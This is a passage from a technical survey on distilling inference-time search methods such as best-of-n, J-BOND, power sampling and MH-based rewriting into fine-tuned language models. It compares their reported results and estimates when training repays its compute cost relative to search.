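with γ between 0 and 1. The forward part is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs. The reverse part is reinforcement learning with the log-rank reward that best-of-n implicitly optimises, apart from a small correction. The method estimates each rank by comparing the response with fresh samples from the base model.

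The experiments on news summarisation used n = 8 and three values of γ. Forward KL alone gave lower-ranked responses than reverse KL alone. With γ = 0.5, the model's responses ranked about as high as with reverse KL alone, and the model came close to best-of-8 on both forward and reverse KL.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues use only the reverse divergence and optimise it with PPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They varied the strength of each training method and plotted win rate and average reward against KL divergence. Their method supplied half the points on the Pareto front in each plot. DPO supplied 42% in one plot and 10% in the other, and PPO on the usual KL-regularised objective supplied 4% and 33% respectively. These shares depend partly on how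 many settings they ran for each method. Best-of-n itself still did better than any of the trained models.

Amini and colleagues also tried plain supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs and got a poor trade-off between reward and divergence. This agrees with the weak forward-only result for BOND. Both comparisons score responses with the same reward that guided training, so they show how well each method imitates best-of-n, not whether people would prefer its answers.

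### Repeated rounds of search and training

One round of distillation can at best match the search that produced the data. A developer can then search with the trained model and train again. If each round reproduces the search exactly, two rounds of best-of-n amount to best-of-n², because each response compared in the second round is already the best of n. Ten rounds of best-of-2 correspond to best-of-1,024, although no round compares more than two responses.

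Sessa and colleagues built a practical algorithm, J-BOND, on this property. For each prompt, it draws one response from the model in training and two from an anchor, a slowly updated copy of that model. It uses the better anchor response for supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning part gives the model's own response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals the log of its rank (0.5).

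On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement-learning method run at four values of β. Google DeepMind used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Its reward kept rising without a fixed β, which Sessa and colleagues count as an advantage, but the number of rounds then determines how strongly the model is optimised. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, four exact rounds of best-of-2 give an average true reward of 0.87, close to the peak, while seven give 0.52 and ten give 0.01.

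A different approach is to define an endpoint that does not depend on the number of rounds. Dai and Du describe one called WIND, short for win rate dominance. The final policy q satisfies

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp( w(x, y)/β )

where w is the chance that y scores at least as high as a response from q itself. If ties are negligible, the solution has a simple form. Let F(u) be the share of the final policy's responses that rank at or below u among the base model's responses. Then

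F(u) = −β · log( 1 − u · (1 − exp(−1/β)) )

At β = 0.2, the WIND policy's median response ranks at the 92nd percentile of the base model's responses. Tilting by the base-model rank with the same β puts the median at the 86th percentile. The WIND policy moves further from the base model because its responses are compared with each other instead of with the base model's, but the base model's factor in the formula keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single response.

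Other searches behave differently when repeated. With a right-or-wrong checker, discarding wrong responses a second time changes nothing if the first round was distilled exactly, because the model no longer gives wrong responses. In practice, later rounds can still help by correcting imperfect training or by solving prompts that supplied no data before. Repeated power sampling quickly concentrates probability on the most likely responses because the exponents multiply, so two exact rounds at α = 4 are equivalent to one at α = 16. In Dymetman's five-response example, where the wrong responses are the most likely, the share of right answers falls from 50% to 31% after one round and to 6% after two.

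### Power self-distillation

Tomihari and Sato tested whether training can replace the slow MH sampler for the power distribution. They ran power sampling at α = 4 on 500 MATH problems that are not in MATH500, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the responses for three epochs. They trained only small adapters (sets of added weights) and kept the original weights fixed. The method, which they call power self-distillation, needs no correct answers or reward model. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, first averaged over four runs and then when keeping whichever of the four responses had the highest likelihood per token.

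| Model and decoding | One response | Most likely of four |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, standard sampling | 50.8 | 68.0 |
| Base model, low temperature | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Base model, power sampling | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| Distilled model, standard sampling | 64.3 | 76.4 |
| Distilled model, low temperature | 72.2 | 76.8 |

With standard sampling, the distilled model recovers 13.5 of the 20.6 points that power sampling adds to the base model. It matches the search only at a low temperature, where it scores 72.2%. The base model scores 68.3% with low temperature alone, which takes no extra computation, so distillation adds 3.9 points. Forward-KL training may explain why the low temperature is still necessary, because the model spreads some probability over unlikely continuations and a low temperature removes much of it.

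The distilled model's samples still vary enough for a small search to help. In the right-hand column, choosing among four ordinary samples raises its accuracy by 12.1 points, to slightly above the best result for the base model.

Results varied more with other models and tasks. For code, Tomihari and Sato trained on 420 basic Python problems and tested on HumanEval. For science, they trained on 250 questions from GPQA and tested on 198 others.

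| Model and test | Base, standard | Base, power sampling | Distilled, standard | Distilled, low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 41.0 | 70.6 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 44.9 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.0 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.6 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 54.9 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
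| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 10.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 27.7 |

The distilled model always beats the base model with standard sampling, but on MATH500 both of the other models fall short of power sampling. The GPQA gain probably comes mostly from better answer formatting. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the base model's score of 10% suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. These comparisons also omit the base model at low temperature, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

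Tomihari and Sato prove a bound on how much of the search's gain carries over. Let Γ be the rise in average true reward from the base model to the power distribution, Δ the range of the true reward, and K the average forward KL divergence from the power distribution to the distilled model. Then

distilled model's gain ≥ Γ − Δ × √(K/2)

The same argument works for any search whose outputs have a higher average true reward. For accuracy, Δ is 1. If Γ is the 20.6 points measured on MATH500, the bound guarantees some improvement only when K is below 0.085 nats, and half the gain only when K is below 0.021. These limits apply to complete responses, so over 500 tokens, 0.021 nats is an average of only 0.00004 nats per token. Fine-tuning on 500 examples is likely to be far less precise than that. The bound therefore explains why a close copy works but does not predict the measured results.

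Two on-policy alternatives did worse. GRPO with the model's own likelihood as the reward left standard-sampling accuracy between 49.5% and 52.2%, and on-policy distillation reached 49.6%. On-policy distillation took 95 minutes per epoch because the model had to generate text during training. Fine-tuning on saved responses took 3 minutes per epoch, but producing those responses had taken more than a day on one GPU. The on-policy distillation result comes from a single checkpoint, so it is weak evidence that the forward divergence is better in general.

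Zenn and Geiping got mixed results from a similar experiment. They sampled responses from Qwen3 base models on six benchmarks, fine-tuned each model on responses to the first half of a benchmark's problems, and tested it on the second half. Their training data came from two faster power samplers, best-of-n with likelihood as the reward, and plain low-temperature sampling. Training on power samples often helped on MATH500. Results varied on the other benchmarks, and low-temperature samples often made better training data.

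Tomihari and Sato do not report results for a model trained on low-temperature samples, so some of their gain might come from training on any reasonably confident responses, which take far less computation to produce. The training also differed between the two papers. Zenn and Geiping trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, while Tomihari and Sato trained for three epochs and tuned the learning rate for each model and task. A developer who wants to try power self-distillation should therefore first train a model on low-temperature samples for comparison.

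### Moving expert solutions closer to the model

Expert solutions can teach a model about problems it never solves on its own, but fine-tuning on them can damage its other skills, partly because their wording is so unlike the model's own. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) uses MH before training to rewrite the solutions in a form to which the base model assigns high probability.

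Let C be the set of responses that keep the content of an expert solution, such as a correct derivation that uses the same ideas. Among all distributions over C, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model is

p_C(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) if y is in C, and 0 otherwise

This is a tilted distribution for a right-or-wrong reward as β goes to zero. Drawing from the base model until a response falls in C would take too long for hard problems, so the proposals use the expert solution. The sampler cuts the current response at a random position and gives the base model a prompt with the question, the expert solution and the text before the cut. It then asks the model to continue in its own words. Because the prompt contains the solution, its distribution κ differs from p, and the acceptance probability is

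min( 1, [ p(new) / p(old) ] × κ(old | new) / κ(new | old) )

The chain favours versions that are likely under the base model when it isn't given the solution. Karan and colleagues prove that, if every response stays within C, no step can increase the KL divergence between the rewritten data and the base model. In practice they rely on the prompt to preserve the content, and report that this works well enough.

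As in power sampling, the method builds the response in blocks. It generates about N·T²/(4B) tokens per example, where N is the number of steps per block, T is the response length in tokens and B is the block size in tokens. The paper uses N = 10 and B = 32, so an example of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 270,000 tokens. This happens only once, before training.

The method was tested on chemistry and medical questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives percent accuracy on the new task and the average over five tests of earlier skills in mathematics, science and general knowledge. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to match the behaviour it shows when its prompt includes the expert solution.

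| Training | Chemistry | Earlier skills | Medical | Earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| One rewrite, no MH steps | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| Solutions rewritten with MH | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

MH gives the best chemistry score and preserves the most earlier skill, but it leads in chemistry by only 25 of 600 questions, not much more than the sampling error. On medical questions it does no better than on-policy self-distillation, and it beats a single rewrite by only 0.1 points on the new task and 0.4 on earlier skills. Letting the model rephrase the medical solutions just once therefore provides most of the protection against forgetting.

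Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on the original solutions to harder MATH problems lowered its accuracy from 31.5% to 24.3%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5%. GRPO on the same problems reached 45.7%, and a version of GRPO that also used the expert solutions reached 47.0%. Running GRPO after fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions gave 54.5%, so search and reinforcement learning complemented each other in this case.

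The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for fine-tuning but used the defaults for reinforcement learning. They also report a much larger lead over GRPO on MATH500, 58.2% to 31.3%, but that gap is hard to interpret. MATH500 includes easier problems than the other test, yet the base model and the GRPO model both scored lower on it, which suggests that the prompt or answer format held them back.

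Two further tests support the explanation that training works better when the data suits the model. In chemistry, as the number of MH steps rose from 0 to 10, the data moved steadily closer to the base model and accuracy tended to rise. Qwen did worse than all the baselines when it was trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo, a different open model. The trained models also solved chemistry problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. Distilling a search that uses only the base model's own samples cannot be expected to do this, because the reward is that search's only source of new information.

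### Accepted and rejected responses

A rejected response is also informative, because it shows the model what to avoid. The procedure is to save it alongside the accepted one and train on the pair. BoNBoN, a best-of-n distillation method from 2024, pairs the best and worst of n responses. It raises the likelihood of the best response and also trains the model toward a specific gap between the two. If the trained model matched best-of-n exactly, the log of its probability relative to the base model's would be higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of

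(n − 1) × ( 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) )

For n = 8, the gap is 18.2 nats. The formula follows from the best-of-n distribution and gives the loss a target, so the gap does not grow without limit. In the film-review test by Amini and colleagues, BoNBoN produced only 4% and 7% of the points on the two Pareto fronts.

An MH chain produces a pair at every step, since it keeps either the current response y or the proposal y′. Treating the one it keeps as preferred may look wrong, because the chain sometimes accepts worse responses. But these exceptions occur at the right rate. Once QAlign's chain has reached its target, the balance condition implies that whenever it compares y and y′, the odds that it keeps y′ are

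exp( (r′ − r)/β ) × L/L′

For responses of equal length, this is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards divided by β. In that case, DPO's ideal solution would be the tilted distribution if its own coefficient were set to 1 and its reference were the base model.

Two conditions are easy to break. Early in a chain, the current response is usually poor, so the better response wins too often. If two responses were equally likely to be the current one and their rewards differed by β, the better one would win 82% of the time instead of the correct 73%. The length factor also makes a response twice as long as its competitor lose two out of three comparisons when their rewards are equal, so training on uncorrected pairs would favour short responses.

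A developer who has the scores can avoid both problems by calculating each preference probability directly from them. The pairs would still be useful because both responses share the text before the cut, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new ending. This is a mathematical argument about an ideal chain, so it does not show how well such training would work in practice.

### The full record of the search

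A model could also learn to carry out the search itself. The developer would record each candidate, its score and the decision to accept or reject it in one long text, then train the model to produce such texts. For a new prompt, the model would propose an answer, judge it, return to an earlier point and try again.

Training the model to reproduce the search's record saves much less computation than training it on final responses. A chain of 128 candidates generates about 64 responses' worth of text, and the trained model would have to generate as much for every prompt. It would also have to predict the scores, since it no longer has the reward model. A shorter record, with one failed attempt and its correction, would require less text but would no longer follow the search's distribution.

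Training on final responses may already teach some of this behaviour. Tomihari and Sato give an example in which the distilled model solves for the fourth corner of a parallelogram. Its response first reaches a point that violates a condition in the question, then identifies the conflict and finds the right answer by pairing the corners differently. One example cannot show how common this is, or whether the training caused it.

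A more straightforward use of the record is as training data for a value model. The score of each new ending in a QAlign chain is an unbiased estimate of the base model's average score when continuing from the cut. The training data should include the rejected endings, because keeping only the accepted ones would make the estimates too high. A chain run for other reasons can therefore supply data for guided generation without extra sampling.

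### Distilling a search over several objectives

BOND, variational best-of-n, power self-distillation and *Finetuning with Sampling* each optimise a single reward or criterion, so their results don't show whether a distilled model would preserve a requested balance between objectives such as helpfulness and safety.

Like any trained policy, a distilled model has one weighting built in, and mixing training data from several weightings does not let users choose among them. In the earlier four-response example, a search that strongly favours helpfulness returns A and one that strongly favours safety returns C. A model trained on equal amounts of both, without the weights as input, would return each half the time, whatever the user wanted.

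Adding the weights to each training prompt could fix this, as in the conditioned models described earlier. Best-of-n can easily produce this training data from one shared pool of responses per prompt. But many weightings select the same response from a pool, so the model would have to learn how responses should change gradually with the weights from differences between prompts.

Thresholds carry over to the trained model less reliably than the weights on each objective. A search can reject every response whose safety score is too low, but a model trained on the passing responses will still sometimes produce one that fails. If it fails 5% of the time, this alone adds only about 0.05 nats to the forward KL divergence of a complete response, so the training loss can be close to its minimum despite these failures. A developer who needs every response to meet the threshold should keep the filter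 after training.

Errors in the rewards also carry over to the trained model. In the example with the flawed reward model, best-of-64 returns a flawed response for 27% of prompts. About 135 of 500 training examples would therefore be flawed, and a model that copied the search exactly would return flawed responses at the same rate from a single draw. Unlike live search, distillation lets people or a stronger judge inspect the 500 saved responses before training, even when checking every answer to users would take too long.

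The distilled model does not have to replace the search completely. Dai and Du describe using it to propose candidates for the original target, with each candidate weighted by

p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / q(y | x)

where q is the distilled model. The division corrects for the responses that training made more common, so the search does not apply the same reward twice. The reward r can also be a new weighted sum, which lets a user change the balance without retraining. This works only if the distilled model still produces the responses that the new balance favours, so here the tendency of forward-KL training to spread over many responses is an advantage. Calculating the weights requires the probability of each complete response under both models, which rules out an API that returns only text.

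## What each choice costs and how to decide

A developer pays for training once per model and weighting, and for search on every prompt. Training is therefore cheaper if enough prompts arrive before the model or the objectives change. Let T be an option's one-off computation and c its computation per prompt. The break-even number of prompts is

(T_training − T_search) / (c_search − c_training)

T_search is often more than zero, because someone has to train the reward models, and guided generation usually needs value models too.

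### What to count

A method that generates more text can still answer quickly, so it helps to measure four things separately. The first is the number of generated tokens, including those in discarded candidates. The second is the number of reward-model passes, since each candidate needs one pass per objective. If two reward models are each as large as the base model, scoring a candidate takes twice as much computation as writing it. The third is delay, which depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. The fourth is memory, which must hold the reward models and each candidate's cache (the stored results that save the model from reprocessing earlier text).

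Training several policies also requires memory to store them. At two bytes per parameter, ten 8-billion-parameter models take up 160 GB, though small adapters on one shared model need far less.

A common estimate is that generating or scoring text takes 2 operations per parameter per token, while training takes 6. By this estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10¹² operations to write or score a 500-token response. If a developer trains a value model of the same size on four responses to each of 100,000 prompts, writing, scoring and training on those responses takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A search that needs a new value model can therefore require as much one-off computation as a training run.

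### A break-even for 8-billion-parameter models

Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO run for TÜLU3-8B took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is as much computation as generating 2.2 million responses of 500 tokens.

For each prompt, best-of-16 writes and scores 16 responses, which takes 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ more than a trained model needs to write one response. The table assumes a suitable reward model already exists and that the trained model answers once.

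| Search | Extra operations per prompt | Prompts that repay one training run | Prompts that repay ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| QAlign, 1,024 candidates | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The last column is for a developer who trains a separate policy for each of ten weightings. QAlign's half-length rewrites take about half as much computation as best-of-n's full responses if both the base model and the reward model reuse their caches for the unchanged text.

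If the reward model doesn't exist yet, search requires training one and DPO does not. Training a reward model of the same size on the same data would take roughly three quarters as much computation as DPO, which also runs a frozen reference model on each preference pair. The break-even between best-of-16 and DPO then falls from 70,000 prompts to about 18,000. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward needs the same reward model as search, so training it doesn't affect the comparison between those two.

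If the DPO model takes a majority vote over 1,024 responses, as in Faria and Smith's comparison, it uses about as much computation per prompt as QAlign with 1,024 candidates. Training then saves no computation at inference, so there is no break-even point, and the choice between the two methods depends on quality.

Operation counts are only a rough guide to cost. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for one recent data-centre GPU, the DPO run would take about 12 hours. Collecting preferences, evaluating the result and paying staff could easily cost more than the GPU time. Failed and exploratory runs also count, so needing three runs to get one good model triples the break-even point. Generation uses a GPU less efficiently than training does, because it produces tokens one after another, so the table probably understates the cost of search.

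The calculation also doesn't account for quality. Best-of-1,024 averaged 12 points below the DPO model with voting in Faria and Smith's tests, so the figure of 1,100 prompts compares two methods whose results differ considerably in quality. Search isn't worth running at any volume if it gives worse answers than ordinary sampling, as power sampling did when Mittal and colleagues tested it on hard maths problems.

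### Measured overheads

Karan and Du estimate the number of tokens that power sampling generates with the formula given earlier for rewriting expert solutions, N × T² / (4B). With N = 10 steps per block, blocks of B = 192 tokens and their average response of T = 679 tokens, power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. At their maximum length of 3,072 tokens, the ratio rises to 40. A response 4.5 times as long thus requires generating about 20 times as many tokens, because each new block adds a round of rewrites that can start anywhere in the text so far.

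The 8.84 figure comes from this formula, not a measurement. It is somewhat low because the formula leaves out the first draft of each block and rounds down the length of the rewrites. A fuller formula in *Power-SMC* gives a ratio of about 12 for the same settings.

Karan and Du say that running power sampling once over a dataset takes about as much computation as one epoch of GRPO, with eight responses per problem, on a dataset of the same size. They count only generated tokens, which understates GRPO's computation because updating the weights on a response takes about three times as much as generating it. With updates included, one epoch of GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 16 responses each, takes as much computation as generating 480,000 responses. At 7.84 extra responses per prompt, power sampling reaches that total after about 61,000 prompts, or after about 15,000 if only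 generated tokens count.

Delay can behave very differently from token counts.

| Method | Generated tokens, relative to one response | Delay, relative to the method's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy composition, 3 candidates | about 3 | 1.16 to 1.20 |
| Policy composition, 9 candidates | about 9 | 1.29 to 1.35 |
| MH power sampling | about 12 at 679 tokens | 10 to 43 |
| Power-SMC, 64 candidates | 64 | 0.76 to 3.14 |
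| Scalable Power Sampling | depends on the lookahead | 2.5 to 3.5 |

Kurennoy and colleagues timed policy composition on one H200 GPU, with one prompt at a time. With equal weights, going from one candidate to nine raised the average number of tokens from 273 to 2,442, but the time rose only from 21 seconds to 28 and peak memory by about 1%. The extra candidates use capacity that a single response leaves idle. A server busy with other users has less idle capacity, and they did not measure how many requests a server could handle per hour. The baseline already runs two specialist policies for every token, and the developer has to train both first.

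An MH chain generates candidates one after another, so it can't use parallel hardware the way independent sampling can. If a server writes 100 tokens per second for one user, a 500-token response takes 5 seconds. Sixteen parallel candidates take little longer if the server has free capacity. A QAlign chain takes about 43 seconds for 16 candidates and about 43 minutes for 1,024, excluding scoring time. This may not matter for an overnight job, since the server can run chains for many prompts in parallel.

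### Faster power samplers

*Power-SMC* applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution. It writes 64 candidates in parallel at a temperature of 1/α and, after each token, multiplies each candidate's weight by

Σ_v p(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1})^α

where the sum is over all possible next tokens v. If α is 4 and the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 0.66. If both have probability 0.5, it is 0.125. Candidates therefore lose weight wherever the model was unsure how to continue. Every 64 tokens, the method draws a new population if a few candidates hold most of the weight.

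The paper proves that 1/α is the best temperature for a sampler that doesn't look ahead, because the factor then depends only on the text so far and not on which token the sampler draws next. Raising the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens also helps, since it gives candidates time to diverge before selection becomes strict. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0% without this gradual increase and to 72.6% without redrawing the population.

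Across four models and four benchmarks, Power-SMC was about 5 to 40 times as fast as MH power sampling, and at least as accurate in 13 of the 16 combinations. It was sometimes faster than ordinary sampling, perhaps because sharper sampling gives shorter responses. Memory use for a 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 15.5 to 18.4 GB, because copied candidates share a cache until they diverge.

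Generating 64 candidates takes less time than MH but more computation. It requires 64 times as much token-by-token work as generating one response, and about five times as much as MH needs for a 679-token response. MH needs as much work only when responses are much longer. The timings come from a standard research library, so specialised serving software could change the ratios.

*Scalable Power Sampling* looks ahead instead. It uses the fact that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are proportional to

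p(v | x, h)^α × E_p[ p(rest | x, h, v)^(α−1) ]

where h is the text so far and the average is over the base model's continuations after v. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. The method takes the most likely next tokens, writes several continuations of each, which can be cut short to save time, and averages their powered probabilities to estimate the second factor. Dividing one estimate by another introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/M with M continuations. A standard correction, which recomputes the result with each continuation left out in turn, makes it shrink as 1/M².

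The *Scalable Power Sampling* abstract reports less than a tenth of the delay of MH. The table's range of 2.5 to 3.5 also comes from *Scalable Power Sampling*, as quoted in *Power-SMC*, which did not time the method on the same hardware.

Training can remove the need for a sampler at inference. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sampler during training instead. The model writes 16 candidates per prompt, a frozen copy of the original model assigns each one a weight, and the model learns from the weighted candidates. With a single response, the trained model achieved 94% of the accuracy gain that the original model gets from 16 candidates. The 94% figure is uncertain because the full gain was only about 12 points, and the standard error for such differences is about 3 points.

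The training run was short, with 300 steps of two prompts each and 16 candidates per prompt, or 9,600 candidates in total. Writing, scoring and learning from them takes about as much computation as writing 48,000 responses. The sampler writes 15 more responses per prompt than the trained model, so training uses less computation overall after about 3,200 prompts if responses are equally long in training and in use.

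### A decision procedure

The order below puts first the questions that can rule out an option.

1. Find out what access the provider allows. Without access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, search is the only choice. Best-of-n needs only complete responses, QAlign has to be able to continue a given beginning, and power sampling and policy composition need token probabilities.

2. Test the reward on a pool of base-model responses, with a trusted judge scoring some of them. If quality falls as n grows, the reward needs repair before either method can use it. If the reward is likely to need more repairs, search is safer because a developer can replace the reward at once. If the pool contains almost no good responses, training on expert solutions or with partial credit is more promising than a larger search.

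3. Decide what will change. Search suits objectives that come and go, or a limit that every response has to meet. If only the weights between fixed objectives vary, a single model that reads them from its prompt avoids the tenfold training cost.

4. Count the prompts expected before the next change that would require retraining. A service with a million prompts a year that revises its objectives every week has only about 19,000 prompts over which to recover each training run. Far below the break-even, search is cheaper, and far above it, training or distillation is. Near it, quality should decide.

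5. Check the response length. Best-of-n with a fixed n costs more in proportion to length, but the n required can grow exponentially, and the cost of MH power sampling grows with the square of length. Long responses favour guided generation or training.

6. Set a limit on delay. A search over whole responses can't show the user any text until it has chosen one, even if all candidates run in parallel. Guided generation can show each block once it is final. If users need the first words immediately, a trained or distilled model is the better choice, and MH chains are best kept for offline work.

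Distillation makes sense when a search already works well and its objectives are settled. Running best-of-16 on 10,000 training prompts and fine-tuning once on the winners takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, a sixth of the DPO run. If the distilled model is good enough to replace the search, it saves that much compute over about 11,000 prompts. A developer who has been serving users with best-of-16 may already have 10,000 winning responses on file. If users' privacy terms allow training on them, the only new compute is the fine-tuning, which the distilled model would save over about 1,000 prompts.

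This suggests that a developer who doesn't know the future volume should start with search, then train once search has used as much extra computation as training would take. The developer then uses at most twice as much extra computation as they would have if they had known the volume and chosen the better method from the start.

### Two cases

One example is a drafting service that answers 50 prompts a day and lets users set the balance between helpfulness and caution at ten levels. Best-of-16 with two 8-billion-parameter reward models takes 3.8 × 10¹⁴ extra operations per prompt. Ten separate policies would need about 25 years to save as much compute as their training used. One conditioned model, trained with the compute of a single DPO run, would need two and a half years, and the service will probably change its base model or objectives before then.

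Search is the better choice here. When a user changes the balance between objectives, the service can reselect from the same 16 candidates instead of generating new ones. It can also require every response to meet a minimum caution score. If the objectives stay the same and volume grows to several hundred prompts a day, a conditioned model becomes worth considering.

Suppose an assistant answers a million prompts a day with one fixed balance between objectives. The same search would use as much extra computation each day as 21 DPO runs. It would exceed the computation of a single run in a little over an hour, and of 100 exploratory runs in under five days. The developer should train the model, first using best-of-n to test the reward and perhaps to produce training data.

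A small amount of search can still be useful after training. Checking each answer with an 8-billion-parameter safety model would double the computation per response, while a 1-billion-parameter model would increase it by only an eighth. If 5% of answers fail the check, regenerating them until they pass adds about 5% more generation and scoring. The developer can also raise the passing threshold without retraining the assistant.
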